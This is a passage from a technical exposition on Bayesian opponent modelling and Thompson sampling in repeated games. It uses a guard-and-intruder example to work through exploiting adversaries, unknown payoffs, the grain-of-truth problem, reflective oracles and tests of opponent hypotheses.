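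One suggested practical safeguard is to include a learning model of the other player among the candidates. Any standard learning method would eventually learn the alternation. As its predictions improved, the posterior would shift towards it, and the agent would choose the right action.

### When wrong candidates do no harm

Albrecht and colleagues also study when a wrong list does the agent no harm. They compare the agent with an ideal one that plans the same way but always knows the other players' true types, including any future changes. If the list isn't critical, fairly weak conditions ensure that the agent can still finish. For example, if the ideal agent is certain to finish, the real agent is too, provided it never enters a situation that the ideal agent would have avoided.

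This says nothing about how long the agent takes. For that, they use a concept from computer science called probabilistic bisimulation, which describes when two random processes behave alike. It requires a way of sorting the game's situations into groups such that:

1. both processes start in the same group;
2. finished situations are never in a group with unfinished ones;
3. from any two situations in the same group, the two processes have the same probability of moving into each group next.

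If such a sorting exists, the two processes have the same probability of being in any given group after any number of rounds. The real agent therefore has the same chance as the ideal one of finishing within any given number of rounds. This holds even if the two agents choose different actions and the candidates predict poorly.

Suppose the other player in the matching task now chooses L with probability 0.6 each round. An ideal agent plays L and finishes with probability 0.6 each round. If the agent's only candidate plays L with probability 0.9, the agent also plays L. One group for "unfinished" and one for "finished" satisfies all three conditions, so this large error in the probability does no harm. If the candidate plays L with probability 0.4, the agent plays R and finishes with probability 0.4 each round. The list still isn't critical, because the agent finishes eventually, but there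 is no bisimulation. The agent has a 78% chance of finishing within three rounds, compared with 94% for the ideal agent.

Efficient algorithms can check whether a bisimulation holds, so a designer can test a list of candidate strategies against particular opponents before using it. But the check requires the opponent's true strategy as an input, so an agent facing an unknown opponent can't run it during play.

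## When the opponent adapts to the agent

The intruder who reacts to the guard follows a fixed rule and doesn't try to avoid capture. A more dangerous intruder deliberately exploits the agent. Suppose it knows the agent's candidate set, starting odds and rule for choosing a gate, but can't predict the agent's coin tosses or random draws. This intruder knows how the agent chooses from the start, whereas the learning program in the poker matches had to discover its opponent's habits during play.

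In the guard game, the posterior depends only on the intruder's past moves, so the intruder can calculate it too. Each night the intruder comes to the gate that the agent is less likely to guard.

### The exploiting intruder

Suppose the candidates are again A and B, who come Left with probabilities 0.7 and 0.3, and the agent starts with even odds. On the first night, a sampling agent guards each gate with probability 0.5, so it catches the intruder half the time. If the intruder came Left, the agent guards Left with probability 0.7 on the second night. The intruder therefore comes Right, and the agent catches it with probability 0.3. These two observations cancel, so the odds are even again and the cycle repeats. On average, the agent catches the intruder on 40% of nights.

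An agent that plays the posterior mode goes through the same cycle, but on the night after a tie it always guards the wrong gate. If the agent always breaks ties the same way, the intruder can predict every move and never gets caught. The same happens if ties never occur, for example because the agent starts out 60% sure of A.

| Way of choosing a gate | Catch rate at even odds | Catch rate on the next night | Average |
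|---|---|---|---|
| Equilibrium play | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Thompson sampling | 0.50 | 0.30 | 0.40 |
| Posterior-mode play or whole-posterior response, random ties | 0.50 | 0 | 0.25 |
| Posterior-mode play or whole-posterior response, predictable ties | 0 | 0 | 0 |

When ties are broken at random, these averages are the same as those against the strictly alternating intruder, because the exploiting intruder also uses each gate once every two nights. An intruder could therefore do just as much damage to a sampling agent by alternating, without knowing anything about the agent's list.

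### Why sampling does better, but still loses

An adversary is oblivious if it fixes its moves in advance, and adaptive if its moves can depend on the agent's past actions. According to *Online Conformal Abstention Under Adversarial Bandit Feedback* (2025), a deterministic learner cannot achieve sublinear regret against an adaptive adversary. In the guard game, for example, an adaptive intruder can always go to the gate that a deterministic agent leaves unguarded, so the agent earns nothing. Guarding the same gate every night would have caught the intruder on at least half the nights, for one of the two gates, so regret grows by at least 0.5 a night on average.

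Sampling does better because the intruder can't predict the draw. But the agent guards Left with the probability it assigns to A being the true strategy, which is usually the wrong probability for defending the gates. In equilibrium, the agent guards Left with the probability that makes both gates equally attractive to the intruder, which depends only on the payoffs. For example, if a catch at Left were worth twice as much as one at Right, the agent should guard Left a third of the time, whatever the evidence about A and B.

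An intruder might hope to do better by coming Left for several nights, until the agent was almost sure of A, and then switching to Right. This doesn't work. Let p(k) be the probability of A after k net Lefts. Coming Left at k and then Right at k + 1 leads to an expected number of catches of

p(k) + 1 − p(k + 1)

The increase from p(k) to p(k + 1) is largest next to even odds, where it is 0.20, so every such pair of nights produces at least 0.8 catches on average. Any move that the intruder doesn't later reverse takes the count further from zero, and the agent catches the intruder on such moves at least half the time. So no intruder can hold the sampling agent's average below 0.40 catches a night.

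The loss grows as the candidates become more extreme. If the two candidate strategies choose Left with probabilities x and 1 − x, where x is above 0.5, the exploiting intruder reduces the catch rate to 0.75 − x/2. The catch rate is 0.475 for candidates 0.55 and 0.45, and 0.30 for 0.9 and 0.1.

Keeping each draw for longer helps an agent explore, but it also makes the agent easier to exploit. Suppose the agent keeps each draw for two nights and the intruder sees where the guard stood on the first. The intruder then knows where the guard will stand on the second night and avoids that place, so the catch rate is at most 25%.

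### A prior over every probability of Left

The steady loss comes partly from having only two candidates. *Thompson Sampling for Adversarial Bit Prediction* (Lewi, Kaplan and Mansour, 2019) studies a problem equivalent to the guard game, but its agent starts by treating every probability of Left between 0 and 1 as equally likely. Each night the agent draws a probability from its posterior and guards Left if the draw is above 0.5.

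They prove that regret against the best fixed gate is at most of order √T for any sequence of moves. Since the agent's probabilities depend only on the intruder's past moves, the result also covers an intruder who adapts. Part of the proof swaps a neighbouring Left and Right. The swap doesn't change how many intruders the best fixed gate catches, so it affects regret only through the agent's results on those two nights. If there have been more Lefts so far, putting the Right first increases regret. Repeated swaps lead to the worst sequences, in which the counts of Lefts and Rights are equal after every second night for as long as possible. The exploiting intruder produces this pattern.

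| Nights | Regret with candidates 0.7 and 0.3 | Regret with every probability possible |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 10 | 3.5 |
| 1,000 | 100 | 12.1 |
| 10,000 | 1,000 | 39.4 |

With two candidates, seeing one more Left than Right always raises the agent's chance of guarding Left from 0.50 to 0.70. With the broader prior, the first Left raises it to 0.75, but an extra Left after 50 of each raises it only to about 0.54, so the agent becomes harder to exploit as the game goes on. This prior still doesn't include alternation, because every strategy in it ignores the history.

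### A game with an unknown payoff

*Matrix games with bandit feedback* (O'Donoghue, Lattimore and Osband, 2020) gives a well-known counterexample to Thompson sampling in which the agent doesn't know the payoff matrix, the table of what it earns for each pair of actions. As in the earlier methods that sample a game instead of an opponent, the agent plays an equilibrium of a matrix drawn from its posterior and keeps no list of opponent strategies.

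The agent chooses a column and the opponent chooses a row. The entries are the agent's payoffs, and the opponent loses whatever the agent gains.

| | First column | Second column |
|---|---|---|
| Top row | r | 0 |
| Bottom row | 0 | −1 |

The agent knows every entry except r, which is equally likely to be 1 or −1. If r is 1, the first column is strictly better than the second against either row, so the agent should always choose it. The opponent should then always choose the bottom row, and the agent's equilibrium payoff is 0. If r is −1, both players should choose each action half the time, and the agent's equilibrium payoff is −0.5.

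Suppose r is really 1, and the opponent knows this and always plays the bottom row. Half the time, the agent draws r = 1 and plays the first column. The rest of the time, it draws r = −1 and chooses a column by coin toss. It therefore plays the second column in a quarter of rounds and loses 1 each time. The agent could learn r only if the opponent played the top row, so its beliefs never change. Its expected regret is 250 after 1,000 rounds and keeps growing at the same rate.

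In the bluffing example, the agent could always learn the truth by calling, but here the opponent controls whether the agent sees the missing payoff. O'Donoghue and colleagues point out that, in a single-player bandit, Thompson sampling can have high regret in a round only if it is also gaining information about the best action. Against an opponent, it can have high regret without learning anything.

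This doesn't show that sampling from a list of opponent strategies would fail in the same game. Suppose one candidate plays the bottom row 90% of the time and the other plays the top row 90% of the time. The agent sees the opponent's row every round, so it would soon become sure of the first candidate. The best response to that candidate is the first column whether r is 1 or −1, so the regret would stop growing.

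### Why optimism avoids the trap

O'Donoghue and colleagues propose upper-confidence play, in which the agent replaces each uncertain payoff with a high but plausible value and plays an equilibrium strategy for the resulting matrix. In the example, the optimistic value of r is 1, so the agent always plays the first column and has no regret when r is 1. If r is −1, the opponent can gain by playing the top row, but doing so reveals r. The agent earns 0.5 less than its equilibrium payoff in that round and can then play correctly.

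In general, the optimistic value of a payoff the agent has observed n times is

average observed payoff + √(2 ln(2T²mk) / n)

where m and k are the numbers of rows and columns and T is the number of rounds. With high probability, every optimistic value is at least as high as the true one. The optimistic matrix then has an equilibrium payoff at least as high as the true matrix, and the agent's strategy guarantees it in the optimistic matrix. The agent can therefore fall short of the true equilibrium payoff only by as much as it overestimates the payoffs of the action pairs actually played. Playing a pair produces data that shrink its overestimate.

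For payoffs between 0 and 1, this gives a regret bound of

1 + 2√(mkT ln(2mkT²))

For a two-by-two game with a million rounds, the bound is about 21,800, or 0.022 a round. It holds even if the opponent knows the true matrix and the agent's probabilities.

In *Variational Bayesian Optimistic Sampling*, O'Donoghue and Lattimore (2021) explain the failure of Thompson sampling by examining its expected payoff. Before anyone learns r, the average equilibrium payoff is −0.25. An optimistic strategy should have an estimated payoff at least this high when uncertain payoffs are estimated generously. Tossing a coin earns −0.5 against the bottom row, and both payoffs in that row are known, so no uncertainty could justify a higher estimate. Their alternative maximises an optimistic estimate built from the posterior and always chooses the first column.

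*Optimistic Thompson Sampling for No-Regret Learning in Unknown Games* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2024) describes a related failure. The agent passes sampled payoffs to a learning rule favouring actions that look better in hindsight than those it played. Against an opponent who plays best responses, there is a positive probability that unlucky early samples keep the agent on the wrong action forever. The paper corrects this by drawing several samples for each payoff and using the highest.

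### What the opponent has to know

The counterexample requires an opponent who knows more than the agent. Suppose the opponent doesn't know r and always plays the bottom row. The sampling agent then averages −0.25 a round whether r is 1 or −1. This is 0.25 below its equilibrium payoff if r is 1 and 0.25 above it if r is −1, so its average regret over the two equally likely values is zero.

Jafarnia-Jahromi, Jain and Nayyar (2021), in *Learning Zero-sum Stochastic Games with Posterior Sampling*, prove that a sampling agent's regret, averaged over the prior, grows no faster than √T, ignoring logarithmic factors. This holds even if the opponent uses the whole history of situations and actions and changes its strategy at any time. They assume that the opponent has no other information about the unknown game and can't trap the agent in a bad situation. *Bayesian Learning in Episodic Zero-Sum Games*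 gives a similar bound for games divided into episodes.

That study's experiments suggest that the opponent's information also matters in practice. A sampling player tried to stay away from a pursuer on a three-by-three grid without knowing exactly how its moves would turn out. Its regret was highest against a pursuer that knew the true game and played its equilibrium strategy, and lowest against one that estimated the game from experience and best-responded to the player's past action frequencies.

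O'Donoghue and colleagues found a larger difference in rock-paper-scissors with unknown payoffs. Thompson sampling did well against a copy of itself, but lost heavily to an opponent that knew the payoffs and the agent's probabilities and always played the best response.

Another experiment used a random game with ten actions for the agent and five for its opponent. In one version, the opponent played a random strategy that changed every 50 rounds. In the other, the opponent knew the game and played best responses. The table shows average payoffs over 1,000 rounds.

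| Agent's method | Opponent that changes at random | Opponent that best-responds |
|---|---|---|
| Thompson sampling, playing equilibria | 0.787 | 0.027 |
| Upper-confidence play, playing equilibria | 0.995 | 0.299 |
| K-learning | 0.935 | 0.421 |
| Exponential weights | 1.092 | 0.180 |
| Thompson sampling, ignoring the opponent | 1.159 | −1.703 |
| Upper-confidence play, ignoring the opponent | 1.269 | −1.710 |

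K-learning is another optimistic method based on the posterior. The last two methods, which treat the problem as an ordinary bandit, earned the most from an opponent that wasn't trying to beat them and lost the most to one that was. Against the best-responding opponent, the upper-confidence version did no better than sampling, so optimism alone doesn't protect an agent that ignores its opponent.

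Maiti, Jamieson and Ratliff (2023), in *On the Limitations and Possibilities of Nash Regret Minimization*, show that the regret of upper-confidence play can grow at least as fast as √T, even in a simple two-by-two game. The opponent causes this by playing close to equilibrium for about half the rounds, then exploiting the remaining errors in the agent's estimates. They give another algorithm whose regret in two-by-two games grows only as a power of log T. For larger games, they achieve this rate only if the agent sees a noisy version of the whole payoff matrix every round.

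Maiti and colleagues measure regret against the equilibrium payoff. They argue that regret against the best fixed action can be misleading when the opponent is also trying to win. In rock-paper-scissors, an opponent can make regret against the best fixed action grow like √T for any agent that keeps this regret low enough. But the opponent may lose a fixed amount per round on average in doing so, which no self-interested opponent would want.

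### One learner playing both sides

Thompson sampling has stronger guarantees when the opponent can't withhold evidence. In *Thompson Sampling for Learning in Zero-Sum Games*, a single learner controls both players. It first tries every pair of actions once. After that, it samples one matrix each round, and both players follow an equilibrium of that matrix.

The study measures performance by the duality gap, which is the total the two players could gain if each switched to a best response to the other. This is stricter than comparing one player's earnings with its equilibrium payoff. If both players always choose rock in rock-paper-scissors, each earns its equilibrium payoff of zero, but each could gain 1 by switching to paper, so the gap is 2.

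If the true game has a unique equilibrium, the expected total gap over T rounds is at most of order √T. It is at most of order log T if the equilibrium is pure, meaning that each player always chooses the same action. The bound is larger for a mixed equilibrium because errors in the estimated payoffs slightly change its probabilities. Small errors don't change the actions in a pure equilibrium, so the learner loses only when it draws a matrix wrong enough to lead to a different action.

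The study also calculates the total gap for mixed equilibria. In the original guard game, where both players should toss a coin, the gap approaches 4.5σ√T, where σ is the standard deviation of the noise in the observed payoffs. With σ = 0.2 and 100,000 rounds, that is about 285, or 0.003 a round.

The hardest part of the proof is to show that the agent keeps collecting useful evidence without deliberate exploration. In each round, the agent has at least a fixed positive probability of drawing a matrix close enough to the truth. When it does, both players use all their equilibrium actions often enough to improve the estimates that matter. The argument fails against O'Donoghue and colleagues' informed opponent because that opponent doesn't follow the agent's draws.

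In experiments on six games, this method ended with a smaller average total gap than upper-confidence play for both sides. One game had several equilibria, so the theorem did not cover it. These results support using Thompson sampling to find an equilibrium, but they don't show that it is safe against an independent opponent.

### A prior over an imagined adversary

Thompson sampling can also have a worst-case guarantee against an independent opponent if the agent uses a suitable prior. Terenin and Negrea (2025), in *An Adversarial Analysis of Thompson Sampling for Full-information Online Learning*, put the prior on the payoffs that an imagined adversary will choose in future rounds. Each round, the agent:

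1. adds up what each action would have earned so far;
2. draws a payoff for each action in every remaining round, including the current one;
3. plays the action with the highest combined total.

In the guard game, under a simple prior of this kind, the intruder tosses a fair coin every night. Suppose 60 nights remain and the intruder has come Left three more times than Right. The agent simulates 60 coin tosses, adds the results to the actual counts, and guards the gate with the higher total. Early in the game, the simulated moves outweigh the few real ones, so the agent is hard to predict. Against the exploiting intruder, its regret over 100 nights is 3.5, compared with 10 for an agent sampling from A and B.

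The agent considers past moves because it is estimating which gate will have been best over the whole game, including the nights already played. If it instead drew a strategy and played an ordinary best response, it would have no reason to consider past moves against a fair coin, since both gates would be equally good.

Terenin and Negrea split regret into two parts. The prior regret is what the agent would expect if the imagined adversary were real, and the excess regret is the additional loss caused by facing a different one. Suppose there are N actions with payoffs between −1 and 1, and the imagined payoffs are independent normal draws with mean zero and standard deviation σ. The two parts are then at most

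σ√(2T ln N) and (2/σ)√(2T ln N)

Choosing σ = √2 minimizes the sum of the two bounds, which is then 4√(T ln N). The paper gives the total as 2√(T ln N), but this doesn't follow from them. On the guard game's scale, the total is about 167 over 10,000 nights, or 0.017 a night. The corresponding bound for exponential weights is 59.

For the result to hold, the agent must know the length of the game in advance and learn after each round what every action would have earned. The payoffs must be bounded, and the imagined payoffs must be independent from round to round. The prior must also be equalizing, which means every action has the same expected payoff in each future round. The real adversary doesn't have to resemble the imagined one and may know the agent's strategy, as long as it can't predict the current draw.

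A candidate set such as A and B does not meet these conditions. Each candidate favours one gate, and the agent's uncertainty about which candidate is true makes the intruder's future moves depend on its past ones. The guarantee therefore comes from choosing a prior that makes the agent hard to exploit, even if the agent doesn't believe its opponent behaves as that prior describes. Like the bound for exponential weights, it covers only regret against the best fixed action.

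## Whether the list can be completed, or its gaps noticed

Terenin and Negrea's prior protects the agent without describing its opponent. An agent that wants to exploit its opponent needs accurate beliefs, which it is sure to get if the opponent's strategy is on its list. Game theorists have studied when a list can be complete in this sense. If a list can't be complete, the agent may still be able to notice that no candidate fits and change its approach.

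### The convergence theorem

In *Rational Learning Leads to Nash Equilibrium*, Kalai and Lehrer (1993) study players who repeat a game forever. Each player knows its own payoffs, sees every action, and maximises its expected discounted payoff given its beliefs about the others. If those beliefs are compatible with the strategies the players actually use, everyone eventually predicts future play accurately. Play then comes to resemble an approximate Nash equilibrium, in which no player could gain more than a small amount ε by changing strategy.

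The beliefs are compatible if they satisfy absolute continuity, which means that a player gives positive probability to every event that truly has positive probability. A prior with a grain of truth, meaning one that gives the true strategy some positive weight w, satisfies this condition because the player's probability for any event is then at least w times the true probability.

Predictions improve because, by the earlier bound, the agent's total log-loss exceeds that of the true strategy by at most ln(1/w). The expected excess in each round is the KL divergence of the agent's prediction from the truth, so these divergences add up to at most ln(1/w) on average, however long the game lasts. If w is 0.01, this limit is about 4.6. In the guard game, the whole-posterior response loses at most 0.1 a night when the divergence is 0.005 or less. The agent can therefore expect to lose more than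 0.1 on at most about 920 nights (4.6/0.005).

Sandroni and Werlang (1995) point out in *A comment on 'Rational learning lead to nash equilibrium'* that absolute continuity is a mild condition in a finite game but a strong one in an infinite game, where it also covers events that nobody can observe in finite time. Suppose the intruder comes Left with probability 0.6 each night and the list contains only A and B. Both candidates give positive probability to every finite record of the intruder's moves. But the intruder is certain to come Left on exactly 60% of nights in the long run, and the list gives this event probability zero.

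The condition is sufficient but not necessary. A prior that treats every probability of Left as equally likely also gives zero probability to a long-run share of exactly 60%. The agent's predictions still approach 60%, because the prior gives positive probability to every range of values around it.

### A list that contains its own best responses

If the opponent also has beliefs and plays a best response to them, the agent's list must include that best response. Leike and colleagues describe a small class of strategies for the repeated prisoner's dilemma that meets this requirement. Each strategy cooperates for some number of rounds t, which can be infinite, and then defects forever. If the other player defects sooner, the strategy defects from then on.

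With the payoffs and the discount of 0.9 used earlier, the best response to t = 10 is t = 9, which defects one round sooner. Suppose the agent thinks the opponent's t is either 10 or infinite. It should defect in round 10 if it gives t = 10 a probability above about 0.85. Otherwise it should cooperate until the opponent defects. Both plans are in the class, and Leike and colleagues note that the best response is in the class for any prior. Two players with such beliefs therefore end up either cooperating forever or defecting forever.

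Adding tit-for-tat to the class breaks this property. Suppose the opponent is equally likely to be tit-for-tat or t = 10, and both players have cooperated for nine rounds. From round 10 on, the best strategy in the enlarged class earns an average discounted payoff of 20.55. The agent can average 20.80 by defecting in round 10, cooperating in rounds 11 and 12, and then continuing to cooperate only if the opponent cooperated in round 12. This plan is outside the class because tit-for-tat never defects first and the other members never cooperate again after defecting. An opponent that reasoned the same way would be missing from the agent's list.

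### The impossibility results

Nachbar's *Prediction, Optimization, and Learning in Repeated Games* (1997) shows that this is a general problem. In many repeated games, if the players' beliefs are diverse enough, each player's optimal strategy is one its opponent was certain it would not play. Nachbar's *Beliefs in Repeated Games* (2003) generalises the result.

Wyeth, Hutter and colleagues (2024), in *Limit-Computable Grains of Truth for Arbitrary Computable Extensive-Form (Un)Known Games*, restate it as four conditions that no set of strategies can satisfy together in games like the guard game:

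- each player learns to predict the other's actions;
- the set still contains a strategy after a simple change to it, such as swapping the names of the actions;
- for every strategy that randomises, the set contains a deterministic one whose every move the random strategy would make with at least some fixed probability;
- each player always has a nearly best response within the set.

The conflict arises in the guard game. Suppose the guard follows a deterministic rule, such as posterior-mode play with predictable ties. An intruder can apply the same rule to the same history and go to the other gate. If the guard's list gave this intruder positive probability, the guard would eventually predict its moves accurately and start catching it. But this intruder never goes to the guarded gate, so it can't be on the list, even though its strategy is the guard's rule with the gates swapped.

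Wyeth and colleagues also discuss a 2001 result by Foster and Young, who add to each payoff a small random amount drawn from a continuous distribution. In the guard game, a player who maximises expected payoff has a reason to randomise only if both gates are worth exactly the same to it. After the random change, the chance of an exact tie is zero, so neither player randomises. If the players could predict each other, the intruder would avoid the guard and the guard would catch the intruder, which can't both happen. The players therefore never learn to predict each other, and play doesn't approach a Nash equilibrium.

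### Reflective oracles

The grain of truth problem is to find a large class of strategies that contains the best responses to beliefs about that class. A direct approach, in which each player's program simulates the other's, would never finish, because the first program would simulate the second simulating the first, and so on.

Leike and colleagues avoid this regress with a reflective oracle, an imaginary device that programs can query about other programs. Each query specifies a program, an input and a probability p. The oracle returns yes if the program's probability of outputting 1 on that input is above p, and no if it is below. If the probability is exactly p, the oracle may answer at random. The programs in these queries can use the oracle too, so a program can even query it about itself.

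The oracle can avoid contradictions by answering at random. Suppose the guard asks it whether the intruder is more likely to come Left than Right, and guards Left if the answer is yes. The intruder asks the same about the guard and comes Right if the answer is yes. Any definite answer to either question leads to a contradiction, so the oracle can be consistent only by answering both at random, with yes and no equally likely. Each player then chooses Left or Right with equal probability, which is the equilibrium of the game.

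The class consists of every strategy that a program can carry out with the help of one particular reflective oracle. It includes all ordinary computable strategies. It also includes best responses, because a program can use the oracle to compare two actions. If the payoffs are between 0 and 1, the program constructs another program that outputs 1 with probability

(value of Left − value of Right + 1) / 2

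and asks whether this is above 0.5. If guarding Left is worth 0.58 and guarding Right 0.42, the probability is 0.58, so the program guards Left. If the two are worth the same, the oracle's random answer decides.

Nachbar's result doesn't apply to this class because the class fails the condition about deterministic strategies. Wyeth and colleagues construct a random strategy in the class that no deterministic member can imitate forever. Foster and Young's result doesn't apply either, because the class is countable and so doesn't allow payoffs to change by arbitrary real numbers. The oracle can also influence the players' beliefs enough to make two actions exactly equal in value.

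Wyeth and colleagues use the class to prove that Bayesian players in a known repeated game approach an approximate equilibrium, which they say the 2016 paper didn't fully establish. Sampling agents also approach an equilibrium when they don't know the rules or that other players exist. More precisely, for any ε, the probability that each player is within ε of a best response approaches 1.

The proof treats the game and the other players as one environment. A program with access to the oracle can carry out Thompson sampling over the class, so an environment in which the other players use it is still one the agent considers possible. The single-agent theorem on asymptotic optimality then applies to each player.

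### What limit-computable means in practice

No ordinary program can act as a reflective oracle, but Leike and colleagues prove that at least one such oracle is limit-computable. A program can therefore print guesses that approach the right answer, but nobody can tell how close the current guess is. A program that estimates π is more useful because we can ask it for ten correct digits and know when it has finished.

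The construction searches through tables of possible answers. At stage k, a table gives the oracle's probability of saying yes to each of the first k questions, in steps of 1/2^k. There are already about 10^30 possible tables at stage 10. The search checks a table by running the programs for a limited number of steps. A table that passes can still fail at a later stage, so no answer is ever certain.

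The theorem also depends on all the players using the same oracle. Wyeth and colleagues call this assumption critical and find it hard to justify for people in general, though they tentatively suggest that it might be reasonable for people who share a culture.

A short list has no such guarantee against an opponent that is also learning. It is complete only if it happens to include the opponent's strategy. Suppose the guard and the intruder each have a list of two fixed probabilities for the other. Each faces a learner whose probabilities change with the history, so both lists are incomplete. If the guard adds the intruder's learning rule to its list, the guard's best response changes, and the intruder's list then needs a new entry. The reflective-oracle class avoids this cycle by including every best response from the start.

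Players can also do without a complete list. In *Learning, Hypothesis Testing, and Nash Equilibrium* (2003), Foster and Young give each player one hypothesis about its opponents' strategies. The player plays a nearly best response to that hypothesis, frequently tests it against recent moves, and adopts a new one if it fails. Foster and Young prove that the players' strategies form an approximate equilibrium at least 1 − ε of the time, although no player initially knows the others' strategies or payoffs.

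### A test for a candidate

The posterior only ranks the candidates against each other, so it can't show whether any of them fits. Against the alternating intruder, the agent's probability for A is exactly 0.5 after 100 nights. But if A were true, the intruder would come Left with probability 0.7 each night, and the chance of 50 or fewer Lefts would be about 1 in 45,000. Under B, 50 or fewer Rights would be just as unlikely. To notice that neither candidate fits, the agent has to compare each one's predictions with what happened.

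Albrecht and Ramamoorthy (2019), in *Are You Doing What I Think You Are Doing?*, turn this idea into a test that also works when a candidate's predictions change with the history. In each round, the agent:

1. records the opponent's actual move;
2. draws a move from the candidate, given the actual history, and adds it to a comparison sequence;
3. draws another N moves in the same way and adds one to each of N simulated sequences;
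4. scores how well each sequence fits the candidate's predictions;
5. checks whether the actual sequence's score is unusual compared with the simulated ones.

The test statistic is

T = (1/t) Σ [z(actual moves up to τ) − z(comparison moves up to τ)]

where z is the score and the sum runs over every round τ up to the current round t. The agent computes T for the actual sequence and for each of the simulated ones. The simulated values show what T would look like if the candidate were correct.

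Albrecht and Ramamoorthy use three scores, separately and in combination:

- the probability the candidate gave to each actual move, divided by the probability of its most likely move, averaged over rounds;
- how close the probability of each actual move is to that of a typical move by the candidate;
- how much the observed frequencies of the actions overlap with the average predicted frequencies.

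Under candidate A, the first score is 1 for each Left and 0.3/0.7, or 0.43, for each Right. An intruder following A would average 0.83, while the alternating intruder averages 0.71.

The distribution of T approaches a normal curve over time but can be lopsided early on, so the agent fits a skew-normal distribution, which is a normal curve with an extra parameter for asymmetry. It divides the height of the fitted curve at the observed T by the height at its peak, and rejects the candidate if the result is below 0.01. The usual p-value measures the area in the tails instead. If the curve is normal, a ratio of 0.01 means that T is about three standard deviations from the centre. A correct candidate would then fail about 0.24% of the time, less often than the 1% that the threshold suggests.

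### How well the test works

Albrecht and Ramamoorthy first simulated opponents that chose actions randomly, with probabilities that changed every round but didn't depend on past moves. They ran 1,000 interactions of 10,000 rounds each, half with the correct hypothesis and half with a wrong one. With most combinations of scores, the test was right in nearly 100% of rounds, even when there were 20 possible actions. Fifty simulated sequences were enough, and each round took less than 10 milliseconds to compute.

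The frequency score did very badly on its own when the hypothesis was wrong, because all these random opponents used each action about equally often in the long run. Adding either of the other scores let the test reject wrong hypotheses, although the combination of the second and third scores was slow when there were many actions.

A wrong candidate can pass all three scores indefinitely. For example, an intruder who repeats a cycle of seven Lefts followed by three Rights comes Left on 70% of nights, as A predicts. The agent catches this intruder on 70% of nights by always guarding Left, while a guard who knew the pattern would catch it every night. The agent could detect the pattern by also scoring how often the intruder repeats its last move. This intruder does so on 80% of nights, while A predicts 58%. But the agent would have to think of this score in advance, which is similar to having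 to think of the right candidate.

Hypotheses about adaptive opponents, whose moves depend on the agent's, were harder to test. Albrecht and Ramamoorthy tried such opponents in the same 78 two-action games they had used to study priors. The test was generally right about correct hypotheses, but its results for wrong ones were mixed. The agent's moves determine which parts of the opponent's strategy it sees, and a wrong hypothesis may differ from the true strategy only in parts the agent doesn't see. Accuracy improved considerably when the agent moved at random, especially against opponents built from decision trees. It stayed fairly low against neural networks, some of which had almost identical action probabilities.

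Random moves can do lasting harm. The earlier prisoner's dilemma opponent defects forever after one defection, so the agent can disprove its belief that the opponent cooperates unconditionally only by permanently ending cooperation.

Even for a fixed opponent, the test can take much longer to reject a wrong candidate than the posterior takes to concentrate on it. In the earlier example, where the candidates are 0.9 and 0.4 and the truth is 0.6, the posterior typically puts 99% on a wrong candidate after 20 nights. Using the first score alone, the agent has about an even chance of rejecting that candidate after 110 nights.

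The best response to a rejected candidate can still be correct. If the list contains A and B and the intruder comes Left with probability 0.6, the test will probably reject A within about 390 nights, even though guarding Left is correct. An agent that repeats the test every night will also eventually reject a correct candidate by chance. Albrecht and Ramamoorthy suggest changing plans only if the test keeps rejecting the hypothesis, and combining the test with other evidence.

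Albrecht and colleagues point out that the agent can also test its whole posterior as a single hypothesis, which predicts each action with probability

Σ P(c | h) c(action | h)

Against the alternating intruder, this average gives Right a probability of 0.42 on every second night. After 12 nights, the intruder has come Right on all six of those nights, which would happen only 0.5% of the time if that probability were correct. The problem would barely show in the frequency score, since the intruder comes Left on 50% of nights and the average prediction is 54%.

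### Adding a candidate that learns

Adding a candidate that learns, as suggested earlier for the matching task, can also help with other inadequate lists. Albrecht and Ramamoorthy mention two earlier programs with such a candidate. One made predictions from similar past situations, and the other used a decision-tree classifier.

Suppose the agent adds a third candidate, a learner, to the list containing 0.9 and 0.4. The learner predicts Left with probability (Lefts so far + 1)/(nights so far + 2), and all three candidates start with equal weight. If the true probability is 0.6 and the intruder comes Left on exactly 60% of nights, the odds favor the learner over the 0.4 candidate by 1.3 to 1 after 20 nights, 10 to 1 after 50 and about 400 to 1 after 100. The agent then guards Left and catches the intruder on 60% of nights instead of 40%.

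This learner would never detect that an intruder was alternating, because it ignores the order of the moves. A learner that keeps separate counts for nights after a Left and nights after a Right would detect it quickly. If that learner starts with the same weight as A and B, its posterior probability is 95% after ten nights, and the agent then catches the intruder almost every time. Learning doesn't help against the exploiting intruder, though, because that intruder can run the same learner and avoid the gate it recommends.

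Nguyen and colleagues' experiments support learning from data when the opponent is outside the library, since their library-free methods did much better than the library-based ones. But more flexible learners don't always adapt well. *Benchmarking the Limits of In-Context Reinforcement Learning for Ad-Hoc Teamwork* (2026) tested AD and DPT, two methods that train a network to adapt to new teammates from the record of play without further training. The methods did moderately better with unseen teammates trained by reinforcement learning than with hand-written ones, but didn't improve strongly during an interaction with either kind. The study tested complete agents, so it doesn't show how such a network would perform as one candidate on a list.

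### Changing how evidence counts

Another possible repair is to raise each likelihood to a power η below 1, which is called tempering:

P(c | history) ∝ P(c) × L(c)^η

Tempering multiplies every step in the log odds by η, so the agent becomes confident more slowly. With candidates 0.9 and 0.4 and a true probability of 0.6, the whole-posterior response typically switches from Left to Right after about six nights without tempering, and after about 60 with η = 0.1. This helps in a short game, but the posterior still eventually concentrates on the wrong candidate. If the prior is even, tempering has no effect on posterior-mode play, because it doesn't change which candidate is ahead.

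Albrecht and Ramamoorthy also analyse a sum posterior, which adds the probabilities of the observed moves instead of multiplying them. It can handle an opponent that switches between always playing one action and always playing another, a case in which the ordinary posterior becomes undefined. But it may not identify the true strategy even when that strategy is on the list. If the opponent always plays one action and the only other candidate plays that action half the time, the true candidate's weight settles at two-thirds instead of 1.

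In the guard game with a true probability of 0.6, the 0.9 candidate gains an average of 0.6 × 0.9 + 0.4 × 0.1 = 0.58 a night under the sum rule. The 0.4 candidate gains 0.48, so an agent that plays the posterior mode now correctly guards Left. However, the rule favours overconfident candidates. Suppose the middle post is available, the true probability is 0.55, and the list contains 0.55 and 0.9. The 0.9 candidate gains 0.54 a night and the true one only 0.505. The agent therefore guards Left, which has a 55% catch rate, instead of the middle post, which has a 60% catch rate.

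The agent can also forget old data by shrinking the log odds each night before adding the new evidence:

new log odds = λ × old log odds + ln(probability A gave the move / probability B gave the move)

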